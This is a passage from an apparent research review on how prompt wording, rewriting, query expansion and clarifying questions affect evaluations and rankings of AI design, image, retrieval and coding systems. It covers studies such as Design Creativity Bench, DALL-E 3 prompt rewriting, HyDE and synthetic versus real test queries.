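Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt in *Design Creativity Bench* by writing two briefs for each of 80 tasks. The two briefs had the same goal and type of page but differed in product area, brand and sample content, not in the way that expert and end-user wording differ. Fifteen models each produced one page for each of the 160 briefs, for a total of 2,400 pages, and human designers also worked from the briefs.

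To compare two pages, the researchers divided each into sections, such as a menu or a table, and used image models to match similar sections. They trained the comparison to be sensitive to parts of the page moving or disappearing, but not to changes in text, icons, spacing or screen width. Page organisation counts for 90% of the similarity score and colour for 10%. *Distinctiveness* is 1 minus similarity.

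| Pages compared | Average distinctiveness |
|---|---|
| One model, two briefs for the same task | 0.581 |
| Two models, same brief | 0.592 |
| A model and a human designer, same brief | 0.764 |
| One model, unrelated tasks | 0.811 |
| Human designers, two briefs for the same task | 0.902 |

Changing the product and content altered a model's page about as much as giving the same brief to a different model did, but it changed the human designs much more. The comparison with humans somewhat favours them, because several designers contributed, they could adapt published designs, and the study didn't measure how much one designer repeats the same ideas. The researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design.

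The models also differed in how much they responded to a changed brief. Average distinctiveness ranged from 0.472 for GPT-6 Astra to 0.634 for GLM-5.3.

Testing for convergence requires comparing the 0.581 figure with the distance between pages generated repeatedly from the same brief. Rusia and colleagues include such repeats in a chart but don't state the value in the text. Even with that value, the comparison would measure the effect of changing the topic rather than the wording. If a new product area has little effect on the layout, casual phrasing may well have even less, but a missing requirement could still matter. The measure would also give little weight to the small features that guidelines often require. Two booking pages could score as nearly identical even if only one had a cancel button.

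The study's other results support the contrast between stated and implied requirements. For each brief, the researchers listed what an appropriate page must contain. For example, a brief for a mortgage application gives the borrower's name, income and purchase price, and the criteria require the page to show all three. Every model met more than 90% of these criteria across the briefs, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the human designs. Most of the criteria in the mortgage example repeat details from the brief, so they are much easier to meet than a principle a tool has to infer from a scenario.

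### Paraphrases and design principles

*Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (Iftikhar and Rausch, 2026) comes closer to the question about wording, because it uses paraphrases, repeated runs and scores for design principles. However, it tests class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they relate, rather than interfaces. Models produced diagrams for a hospital billing system and a network of weather sensors. Each task had three paraphrased descriptions, none of which named a design principle.

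Three models received each description ten times under each of three prompting methods, for a total of 540 runs. The first method gave only the task, the second added general design rules, and the third added rules plus examples of better and worse diagrams. The authors scored each diagram 0, 0.5 or 1 on two principles, *abstraction* (putting what related parts have in common into one general part) and *encapsulation* (keeping a part's data private).

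They also calculated a stability index:

SI = 1 / (1 + σ²(prompt) + σ²(run))

The two variances measure how much the results differ between paraphrases and between repeated runs. An index of 1 means no variation. The average scores and counts of changed scores in the table come from the paper's individual results, with 12 combinations of task, principle and model for each method.

| Prompting method | Average principle score | Combinations whose score changed with the paraphrase | SI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SI, GPT-4o mini | SI, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
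|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.29 | 2 of 12 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.905 |
| Design rules added | 0.42 | 0 of 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.905 |
| Rules and examples added | 0.67 | 0 of 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.907 |

Adding information about good design changed the scores much more than paraphrasing the task did. Paraphrasing mattered in two cases, both involving Claude. For the hospital system, Claude kept data private under two paraphrases but not under the third.

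The index alone can't show whether wording mattered more than chance, because it adds the two variances together. However, the paper reports that Claude's diagrams were highly consistent when it received the same text again but varied between paraphrases. In the sensor task, the researchers compared the main parts of Claude's diagrams with those in an expert's reference diagram, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Claude scored 0.63 with one paraphrase and about 0.10 with each of the others.

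GPT-4o mini was perfectly stable under the task-only method, but its diagrams converged on a poor design, scoring 0 on both principles in both tasks. Claude became more stable once it had the rules, but the improvement is less impressive because Claude then scored 1 on encapsulation and 0 on abstraction every time, and both scores are at a limit of the scale.

All three models are old, and Iftikhar and Rausch describe the study as preliminary. They wrote the paraphrases themselves, so the paraphrases may not differ in the way an expert's wording differs from an end user's. Still, the result shows that models can differ sharply in their sensitivity to paraphrase on the same design task.

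### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests several tools on the same interface tasks in both expert and end-user wording, with repeated runs, and a search of recent papers in December 2026 found no other study that does. The closest may be a study by Leedy and colleagues, summarised by Huq and colleagues, that gave website builders prompts with three levels of attention to accessibility. It varies how much information the prompts contain about a guideline, but it doesn't compare experts' wording with end users'.

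The experiment would start with people who actually need a page, such as restaurant owners. Each owner would type a request to a tool in their usual way. A designer would then interview the owner and write a proper brief for the same need. The researchers would add two more versions. One would state all the facts in the brief in the owner's casual style. The other would be the owner's original request plus the sentences that hint at design guidelines.

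Every tool would receive all four versions several times. Judges who didn't know which text had produced which page would score all the pages for a task on the same list of guidelines, and the owner would say whether each page met the need. The different comparisons would answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Designer's brief and owner's request, within one tool | How much does a benchmark-style prompt overstate the tool's score? |
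| The size of that difference in each tool | Does wording change which tool is better, or by how much? |
| Designer's brief and the same facts in casual style | Does style matter when the information stays the same? |
| Owner's request with and without the cues | Does the tool respond to cues or rely on its defaults? |
| Pages from different wordings and pages from repeated runs | Do the outputs converge? |

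The tasks would need to be neither too easy nor too hard for the tools, so that floor and ceiling effects didn't hide a difference.

Huq and colleagues' repeated runs give a rough idea of how many pages the experiment would need. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average range of 6.6 points across three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points for one run. The difference between two single pages would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. A researcher would need about 27 pairs of pages for each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect of wording at the 5% significance level. The number would be higher if the effect varied from task to task, and detecting a difference between tools would take even more pages.

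The experiment may be missing because it would take so much work. Running 24 tasks on five tools, with four versions of each task and five runs of each version, would produce 2,400 pages, twenty times as many as in Design Theater. Two judges scoring two principles on every page would make 9,600 judgements. Programs could easily check contrast and labels, but people would still have to test whether a guest who picked the wrong day could change the booking.

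## Whether rewriting, expansion and clarifying questions remove the difference

Many products automatically try to turn a user's short request into a more detailed one. They may rewrite the request, expand it before searching a collection of documents, or ask the user a clarifying question. Any of these steps can improve results without reducing the effect of wording. For example, if a rewriter raises the scores for a detailed request and a sparse one by ten points each, both users benefit but the gap between them stays the same. Most tests of these steps measure the quality of results, and only a few provide evidence on whether the gap narrows.

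### Rewriting towards a known target

By default, when a program used OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3, GPT-4 first rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail. The user never saw the new version. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment from December 2023 on this rewriter. Newer models have since replaced both of the image models tested, but the design is still unusual because the researchers knew exactly what image each participant was trying to produce.

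Each of the 1,893 participants saw one of 15 target images, which came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. They had 25 minutes to reproduce the image by writing prompts, and had to submit at least ten. The models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to stand alone. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

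The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three arms:

- DALL-E 2, an older model with no rewriter
- DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriter
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction that told GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone

Participants didn't know which model they were using, or that anything might alter their prompts. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to the target. CLIP is a neural network that represents pictures as lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists.

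With the rewriter suppressed, DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on this measure, or about 0.19 standard deviations. With the rewriter on, it won by only 0.0069. Rewriting reduced the gain from the better model by 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The hidden instruction greatly reduced rewriting but didn't stop it completely, so the rewriter's full effect may have been larger.

Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. GPT-4 had no access to the target image, so its additions might not match it. Suppose the target shows a red chair against a bare wall, and the participant types "red chair in an empty room". Adding afternoon sunlight and a wooden floor may make the picture more attractive but less like the target. The participant could rule out the sunlight in the next prompt, but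 GPT-4 would rewrite that prompt too. Participants couldn't see the rewriting, so they also couldn't tell whether a change in the image came from their own words.

Copying a particular image is a strict test. Someone who just wants a nice picture of a chair might like the sunlight. The 58% figure is best read as a measure of how much rewriting hurts results for people who already have a definite picture in mind.

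### Prompts that suit one model

Participants using the unmodified DALL-E 3 also wrote longer prompts than participants using DALL-E 2, by 24% on average, and the difference grew over the ten attempts. To measure the effect of the different prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran both groups' prompts through both models. The table shows how similar the resulting images were to the target, relative to the images DALL-E 2 made from the prompts written for it.

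| | Images from DALL-E 2 | Images from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

About half of the total gain came from the better model and half from the better prompts. The longer prompts helped DALL-E 3 but made no detectable difference to DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 therefore leads by 0.0144 on the longer prompts and by 0.0084 on the shorter ones, and the size of its lead depends on whose prompts the evaluator uses.

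The participants had no special training and adapted within a single session, so a collection of real requests may become outdated soon after users move to a new model.

### Rewriters that learn from images

Developers now train prompt rewriters using the images that the rewritten prompts produce. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewriter for Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several detailed versions of each short prompt, and professional annotators chose the version that gave the best image. The rewriter learned from about 485,000 such examples. In a second stage, the rewriter wrote eight versions of each new prompt, the image model generated an image from each, and a scoring model graded the images on requirements such as counting and negation. Training then made rewrites like the high-scoring ones more likely.

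The rewriter raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points across 24 kinds of requirement. Counting improved by 15.0 points, while the placement of text in the image got 0.7 points worse. This is weak evidence about casual requests, because the English test prompts are around 500 characters long. The short training prompts didn't come from users either. A captioning model wrote them to describe existing images, whereas a user may give only a purpose, such as a flyer for a school fair, without saying what the picture should show.

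Processing a prompt can add details the user didn't want. Under its instructions, for example, Gemini should assume a photograph if a prompt mentions no style, unless the content suggests otherwise, although another rule in the same list partly contradicts this. This default suits most people who ask for a dog on a beach, but anyone who wants a watercolour has to say so.

In *Qwen-Image-PE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected well-designed images, had a model describe each one in detail, and trained a rewriter to produce such descriptions from short requests. They then improved the rewriter by comparing different images for the same request side by side and rewarding better lighting, composition, layout and detail.

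The largest version raised Qwen-Image-2.1's score on Qwen-Image-Bench from 54.4 to 62.2. Expert annotators also compared images from rewritten and original requests in 500 cases. They preferred the image from the rewritten request more often, by a margin of 35 percentage points.

Rewriting helped only when it added a lot of detail. Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller rewriter on increasingly detailed descriptions. The two versions trained on the least detailed descriptions scored 44.7 and 51.4, both lower than the original requests, while the other two scored 55.4 and 57.3.

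Extra detail raised scores here, although it had hurt the participants who were trying to copy a target. The two results are compatible because neither the benchmark's scoring model nor the annotators had made the requests. They could judge whether a picture was good and matched the words, but not whether it was the picture someone wanted. A rewriter can do well on such a test by making attractive choices for the user.

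*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, proposes that a rewriter should leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged, so that at worst the user gets what they typed. But it is hard to tell which prompts are clear. A user who would accept any dog and a user who wants a greyhound may both type "dog on a beach", which is a complete description only for the first.

### How far rewriting evens out style

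None of these studies gave a rewriter several wordings of one request and compared the resulting images with repeated runs of a single wording. The evidence on whether rewriting makes the text itself more uniform is better, though it comes from stories rather than requests. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts and transcripts of speech.

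All three models changed the stories in the same direction on each of 13 markers of style. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and words became 8.5% longer on average. Telling the models to "improve" the story rather than just "rewrite" it made little difference. Telling them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

Texts can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, so Van Nuenen also measured how much the stories differed from one another. On a wider set of 58 features, variance fell for 60% in GPT-5.4's rewrites and 78% in Claude's. But Claude's rewrites were only 9% closer to their common centre than the originals had been, so most of the variation in style remained.

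Even so, the rewrites lost much of the style that identified each author. Van Nuenen matched each rewrite, by style alone, to the most similar of the 300 originals. The match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. A rewriter can evidently obscure an individual style without making all texts alike.

Explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore" also became rarer in the stories, and abstract nouns became more common. If the same happened to requests, it could remove useful information, since a phrase like "because many guests are over seventy" may be the only hint that a page needs large text.

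A rewriter trained for one purpose probably makes prompts more uniform in style than a general model does. Zhang and colleagues compared rewritten prompts with the captions used to train their image model. Word frequencies in their own rewriter's prompts were much closer to those in the captions than word frequencies in prompts from Qwen-3.8-Max, a general model. The Jensen–Shannon divergences were 0.105 and 0.229, where lower means closer. Such a rewriter brings differently worded requests closer to one style, but two prompts in the same style can still describe different pictures.

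Small remaining differences in wording may affect an image model's output. The Boogu report shows two Chinese prompts for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style, identical except that one omits the character for "and". Without that character, the words form a familiar four-character idiom, and the model drew a markedly different image. This is a single example, and the report doesn't compare the difference with the variation between repeated images from one prompt.

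### Rewriting built into the image model

An image model can also get the effect of rewriting without a separate rewriter. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) trained that effect into the *text encoder*, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. Those numbers guide the rest of the model as it starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image.

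The researchers had a large language model rewrite about 65,600 prompts. They then adjusted the encoder so that, at each step, the plain prompt steered the image in nearly the same direction as the rewritten one would. They also set aside extra positions in the encoder's output and trained these to represent the words the rewriter had added, such as "bare" and "snow-covered" for "a cherry tree in winter".

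The tests separated prompts that only need more detail from prompts whose content a model has to infer. The winter cherry tree belongs to the second kind, since the ordinary model drew it in blossom. The table shows the share of requirements met by images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Encoder and prompt | Prompts that need detail | Prompts that need inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, plain prompt | 69.3% | 37.7% |
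| Ordinary encoder, rewritten prompt | 72.1% | 50.8% |
| Trained encoder, plain prompt | 72.4% | 43.0% |
| Trained encoder, rewritten prompt | 73.1% | 53.0% |

The trained encoder did as well as the rewriter on prompts that need detail, and kept 41% of the rewriter's benefit on prompts that need inference. It added 1% to image generation time, compared with 64% for the rewriter.

The table also shows how much lower scores are with plain prompts than with rewritten ones. With the ordinary encoder, the gap is 2.8 points on prompts that lack only detail and 13.1 on prompts that require inference. With the trained encoder, the gaps are 0.7 and 10.0. Training therefore removed most of the gap on prompts that lack only detail, but less than a quarter of it on prompts that require inference.

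These scores are averages, so similar scores don't mean that the plain and rewritten prompts produced similar pictures. The requirements also follow from common knowledge, such as that a cherry tree has bare branches in winter. Almost every user would want them met, so the tests don't cover preferences that differ between users.

### Expansion before a search

Systems that answer questions from documents often expand a query before searching. The encyclopedia chatbot that Hussain and Nielbo studied can do this in two ways. In the simpler one, a language model adds related terms to the query. In the other, *hypothetical document embedding* (HyDE), a language model writes an imaginary passage that would answer the query, and the system looks for real passages with a similar meaning. The query "Human anatomy" gives little information about what a useful article would contain, but an imaginary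 paragraph about bones, muscles and organs closely resembles the real article. Mistakes in the imaginary text matter less than they would in an answer, because the chatbot writes its answer from the real passages.

The chatbot declines to answer if its search finds nothing. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured *coverage*, the share of queries for which the search returns at least one source, for the 1,000 real queries and the three synthetic sets described earlier. In the table, "hybrid search" combines word matching with search by meaning, and the range shows the lowest and highest coverage among the query sets.

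| Search method | Real queries | Range over the four query sets | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning only | 62.6% | 57.3–78.6% | 21.3 |
| Hybrid search | 72.2% | 62.3–79.4% | 17.1 |
| Hybrid search with added terms | 77.9% | 77.6–84.9% | 7.3 |
| HyDE | 86.4% | 86.4–95.4% | 9.0 |

HyDE and adding terms both raised coverage on real queries and cut the spread between query sets by roughly half or more. HyDE raised coverage more, while adding terms left a slightly smaller spread.

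The three synthetic sets ask the same questions in different words, so comparing them shows the effect of wording. With hybrid search, one synthetic set had the lowest coverage of all the sets and another had the highest, a difference of 17 points. With HyDE, coverage for all three was between 93% and 95%. A language model also graded the HyDE answers from 1 to 5, and the three averages were 4.607, 4.610 and 4.610.

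This is strong evidence that HyDE can nearly remove the effect of wording on average results. It doesn't establish full convergence, because the study doesn't report whether the three versions of a question led to the same article or answer.

The real queries still scored lower than the synthetic questions, with 86.4% coverage and an average grade of 3.944. Wording may not be the reason, because every synthetic question has a source article, whereas visitors may look for things the encyclopedia doesn't cover.

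Hussain and Nielbo's data show that the benefit of expansion varies with wording. HyDE added 14.2 points of coverage on real queries and 32.9 on the keyword rewrites. They emphasise a different contrast, writing that synthetic queries make a language model's help seem necessary for over 90% of queries, while only 27.8% of real queries need it. The second figure is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing, but the first seems to come from HyDE's coverage on synthetic queries, which is a different quantity. Hybrid search found nothing for about 21% to 38% of the synthetic queries, depending on the set, a range that includes the 27.8% for real queries.

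Expansion can also make an answer worse. For the 722 real queries where hybrid search found sources, HyDE gave an equally good answer in 59.6% of cases, a better one in 19.3% and a worse one in 21.2%. The losses were also larger, averaging 2.0 points against 1.3 for the gains. When a visitor types the exact name of an article, word matching finds it, but the hypothetical passage HyDE generates may lead the search to a related article instead.

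One remedy is to expand a query only after a plain search fails. Hussain and Nielbo ran hybrid search first, added related terms if it found nothing, and used HyDE as a last resort. On real queries, this sequence raised the average grade from 3.944 to 4.084 and cut the average response time from 96 to 66 seconds. They also tried to predict from the query alone whether it would need expansion, but every method did poorly because that depends on what the encyclopedia contains.

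### Asking the user

A clarifying question can add information that no rewriter has. If V is what the user wants, W is the request and A is the answer to a question, then:

I(V; W, A) = I(V; W) + I(V; A | W)

The last term is the information the answer adds about the user's wishes beyond what the request contained. A rewriter works without A, so it can't gain this information. In the earlier example of the empty settings file, where four behaviours were equally likely, one multiple-choice question could supply both missing bits. A question that nearly everyone would answer the same way, such as whether the text should be legible, adds almost nothing and wastes the user's time.

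*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. In its example, a hiker with no prompting experience asks for "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main element should be and shows pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The hiker clicks on the mountain, and the system asks another question.

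The system keeps a list of visual features and the values the user has chosen for them. A language model suggests features still undecided and estimates which complete designs would fit the choices so far. The system picks the question likely to reduce uncertainty the most. Showing pictures helps people who can recognise what they want but struggle to describe it. Users can also edit the list directly, and the system turns it into a prompt when they are ready.

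In a study, 128 participants chose their own tasks and rated the match between the images and their intentions 19.8% higher with this system than when they wrote prompts by hand. They didn't report a heavier workload. The participants were the right judges because only they knew what they had wanted, but people may also rate an image more generously after making a series of choices about it. The study compared the system with manual prompting, so it doesn't show how much better questions are than an automatic rewriter.

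Some participants discovered preferences that they hadn't been able to put into words at the start. This complicates the equation above, which treats the user's wishes as fixed before the conversation begins. It also means that even a better-worded first request couldn't have included some of the missing information.

Clarifying questions should make the first wording matter less. Two people who want the same icon will probably choose the same pictures, however they phrased their requests. But the system bases its questions on the first prompt, so different wordings can lead to different questions. Wen and colleagues measured how well images matched people's intentions, but their user study didn't test whether different first prompts for the same intention led to the same image.

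The most valuable question a coding agent could ask would often be about the desired behaviour, but Claude Code rarely asked for clarification in the logs of real sessions. Clarifying questions are harder to test than rewriting because somebody has to answer them. A benchmark could give a language model the full issue report and have it play the user, but that simulated user would have an exact answer to every question, while some real users haven't yet decided what they want.

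### Which systems gain most

HyDE and the trained text encoder both narrowed measured gaps between wordings, though the encoder did so mainly on prompts that lacked only detail. Studies have so far shown only that separate image rewriters raise average scores and that clarifying questions leave users more satisfied, not that either narrows the gap. A processing step can also help one system more than another.

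Zhang and colleagues tested their rewriter, without retraining it, on four image models besides their own. The table gives the Qwen-Image-Bench scores of all five models with the largest version of the rewriter.

| Image model | Original requests | Rewritten requests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 7.8 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 51.1 | 59.1 | 8.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 50.5 | 54.4 | 3.9 |
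| Krea 2 Turbo | 49.8 | 56.3 | 6.5 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 7.2 |

Every model improved with rewriting, but FLUX 3 Image Klein gained twice as much as FLUX.2-dev. Krea 2 Turbo started 0.8 points behind FLUX.2-dev and finished 1.9 points ahead. A smaller version of the rewriter also reversed the order of these two models. The other nine pairs kept their order, and the gap between the best and worst models hardly changed.

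Abdulrahman and colleagues found that using the same rewriter for two image models almost closed the gap between them. On plain prompts that need detail, FLUX.2-klein met 85.3% of requirements and Qwen-Image-2.1 met 76.9%. After rewriting, they met 87.6% and 86.2%. On prompts that need inference, rewriting reduced the gap from 5.4 points to 0.2. Much of FLUX.2-klein's lead therefore came from handling plain prompts better, and that lead would matter little in a product that rewrites every prompt.

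The Boogu report argues that different image models need different rewriters, because developers train them on captions in different styles and tune them towards different tastes. It concludes that comparing two models on an identical prompt is often unfair, and that each should receive a prompt adapted to it. The report offers no experiment to support this, and Zhang and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the claim, that every model needs its own rewriter. Their rewriter, trained with Qwen-Image-2.1, did about three points better than the developers' own rewriters on both HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein. The unequal gains in the table are consistent with a weaker claim, that a rewriter helps most models but suits some better than others.

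The Boogu team's own scores show another small reversal when a rewriter is added. On the Chinese prompts of Qwen-Image-Bench, their fast Turbo model beat their slower Base model by 51.5 to 51.0 without a rewriter, but Base beat Turbo by 53.6 to 53.1 with one. The same reversal occurred on the English prompts, although all these gaps are smaller than a point.

At the Danish encyclopedia, the choice of test queries changed which pipeline looked better. Using HyDE for every query scored 0.139 higher than the step-by-step sequence on the synthetic keyword rewrites, on a five-point scale, but 0.140 lower on real queries. An evaluator who had only the rewrites would have chosen the slower pipeline and given visitors worse answers.

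## When a comparison between systems still holds

A benchmark can overstate how well every system serves its users and still rank the best one first. The most direct way to check is to rank the same systems on both benchmark wording and user wording. Researchers have done this for search, chatbots and coding models, and the rankings agree in only some cases.

### A lead that disappeared

Kucia and Gawlik compared three ways of searching the pages behind the Warsaw chatbot. Two use *dense* retrieval, which looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the question's, and differ only in their database, ChromaDB or Qdrant. The third, a *hybrid*, combines dense retrieval in Qdrant with BM25's word matching. The table gives Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results. The student column covers the 165 questions that at least one page could answer.

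| Search method | Generated questions | Student questions | Fall | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.293 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 0.849 | 0.545 | 0.304 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 2.70 |

Someone who relied on the generated questions would choose the hybrid. On the students' questions it has no advantage, and it takes eight times as long as ChromaDB. The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the hybrid's lower score on them, since it averaged 0.896 and never scored below 0.824 across 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions.

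The hybrid lost its lead, but it trails by only three of the 165 questions (87 against 90, or 0.527 against 0.545). A gap that small is no evidence that the hybrid is worse, so Kucia and Gawlik's conclusion that the ranking inverts is too strong.

Even the hybrid's loss of its lead is uncertain. It led dense search in Qdrant by 4.7 points on generated questions and trailed it by 1.8 on student questions, a shift of 6.5 points. The paper gives a confidence interval for each method's fall but not for the difference between the falls. The uncertainty in the student result depends on how often the two methods disagreed. If they disagreed on 15 questions, the 95% interval for the hybrid's lead among students would run from about −6.4 to +2.8 points, which excludes the 4.7-point lead. With 31 disagreements, the interval would reach +4.8, so the hybrid could be as far ahead among students as on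 the benchmark.

ChromaDB and the hybrid also have identical scores for student questions, to three decimals, on all five measures in the paper, although they differ on all five for generated questions. Two different search methods could produce this result by chance, but the figures are worth checking.

A program that ignored the question and always returned the five pages students asked about most would also score 0.545. On the generated questions, this approach scores only 0.233. These scores slightly overstate how well a fixed list would do, because choosing the five pages requires knowing the answers to the test questions. The search methods put the right page first for about 32% of student questions, compared with 25% for a program that always returns the university calendar. Still, a high Hit@5 on the student questions partly reflects how often students need the same few pages, so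 equal scores are weak evidence that the three methods are equally good at finding pages.

### Why word matching depends on the length of the question

BM25 gives a document points for each word it shares with the query:

score(query, document) = sum over the query's words of (rarity of the word × its weight in the document)

BM25 gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. A word's weight in a document also rises each time it appears there, but by less with each repetition. A 16-word question generated from a page is likely to contain several of that page's rarer words, which together help identify the page. The query "Timetable?" contains only one word, which may occur on dozens of pages, so BM25 can do little to distinguish them. The hybrid then combines this nearly arbitrary ranking with a useful one.

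This explanation fits the SQuAD results, where questions from writers who had the passage in front of them favoured word matching. But Kucia and Gawlik didn't vary length on its own. To check whether topic explained the lower scores, they compared questions within the same category, such as scholarships or internships. The fall remained significant and appeared in six of the seven largest categories that both sets share. The exception was class schedules, where the students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page.

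The check's categories are broad, so students and Gemini Notebook could still have asked about different pages within the same category. The check also covers only the fall in scores, so it can't show whether wording or topic removed the hybrid's lead. A cleaner test would keep the target pages fixed, cut the generated questions to about six words, and expand the students' questions into full sentences. If BM25 helped only with the long versions of both sets, length would explain the loss of the hybrid's lead.

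### Differences that carry over

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings from human and generated questions on four datasets. Two were public, SQuAD and a set of ambiguous questions called ASQA. The other two came from real queries to assistants inside the software company Pega, after an expert had removed irrelevant ones from at least one of the sets. Each dataset had about 100 human questions and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the same documents.

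The first experiment varied how much text the system retrieved. One version received a single passage, the standard version up to five, a third up to ten, and a fourth always ten, even if they matched the question poorly. The rankings from human and generated questions mostly agreed. Kendall's tau averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 when they used a measure of similarity in meaning.

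These figures are coarse because four systems form only six pairs. Reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, so perfect agreement on two datasets and one reversal on each of the others would average about 0.84. The ranking was also easy to find, because more text led to better answers on most datasets and measures, and a system that reads only one passage is at a disadvantage on almost any set of questions.

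Context precision, which measures how well the search places relevant passages near the top, gave a very different result, with an average tau of 0.08. On generated questions, the first passage was usually enough, so every version scored near the maximum. These high scores hid a weakness that mattered to real users, since the one-passage version did clearly worse on most of the human sets.

The second experiment kept the search fixed and varied which of five language models wrote the answers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku or a small Llama model. The two rankings often disagreed, and tau was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that generated questions are simpler and more specific, which leaves less room for models to answer differently. GPT-4o might also have benefited because it wrote those questions and their reference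 answers.

The human data has a similar problem, since Pega's reference answers were edited from its own assistants' answers and may favour models that write like those assistants. Reference answers can't fully explain the inconsistency, because two measures that don't use them were also inconsistent. The experiment compared at most five models and included no significance tests, so it shows that generated questions can misrank language models but not how often they do.

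Generated questions may not be safe for comparing search methods. The four versions in the first experiment all used the same dense search and differed in how much text they passed on. The methods in Warsaw differed in whether they matched words, which makes them respond differently to how someone phrases a question.

Studies with more systems show fairly good agreement, provided the scoring is good. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) ranked 31 systems from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by NIST, on real and generated queries. When people judged which passages were relevant, tau between the two rankings was 0.815, so about 43 of the 465 pairs of systems changed order. *NormasTCU* (2026) uses a convention from the retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees that treats rankings as functionally equivalent if tau is at least 0.9 and noticeably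 different if it is below 0.8. The 0.815 result falls just above the lower threshold. Tau fell to 0.157 when only sparse relevance judgements were available for the generated queries, so for these systems the scoring method affected the rankings far more than the source of the queries did.

*Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) also found similar rankings on real and generated queries. However, the generated queries slightly underestimated systems that didn't use GPT or T5, the model families that wrote them. That overlap in model families is a plausible cause. The effect is small and would matter most to someone choosing between a GPT-based search system and a simpler one with nearly the same score.

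### When the criteria belong to the user

In the search studies, a page either answers a question or doesn't, but what counts as a good chatbot answer may also depend on who is asking. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try models on their own tasks and judge the results by their own standards. Of the 51 mostly technical people they surveyed, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

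The researchers automated the practice with four invented users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. They took 100 short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and gave models the original prompts, neutral paraphrases, and versions rewritten to suit each user. If only one of two models solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, language models compared the answers on criteria such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, weighted by that user's priorities. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model also made by OpenAI.

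| Invented user | Original prompts | Neutral paraphrases | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Changing only the criteria raised GPT-5.1's win rate on the original prompts from 3% by the beginner's standards to 91% by the advanced developer's. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long ones, as a tutor would.

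Personalising the prompts changed the results again. Unlike the benchmark prompts, the personalised ones showed when a beginner was asking, and GPT-5.1 then won most of the beginner's comparisons. The study tested four pairs of models with four users, for a total of 16 match-ups. By the paper's percentages, personalised prompts put a different model ahead in seven of them. Neutral paraphrases did so in only one, which was already close. This resembles the pattern for coding agents, where added or missing information affected results more than style did.

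The personalised results are less certain than the size of the changes suggests. Six graduate students agreed with the language model judges on 89% of a small sample of original prompts, but the check on personalised prompts was inconclusive. GPT-5.1 wrote many of the personalised prompts and was one of the judges in its own match-ups, though the trends were mostly similar when another model wrote the prompts. The rewrites also changed length, context, constraints and requested style at the same time, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

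### Brief and detailed openings with current coding models

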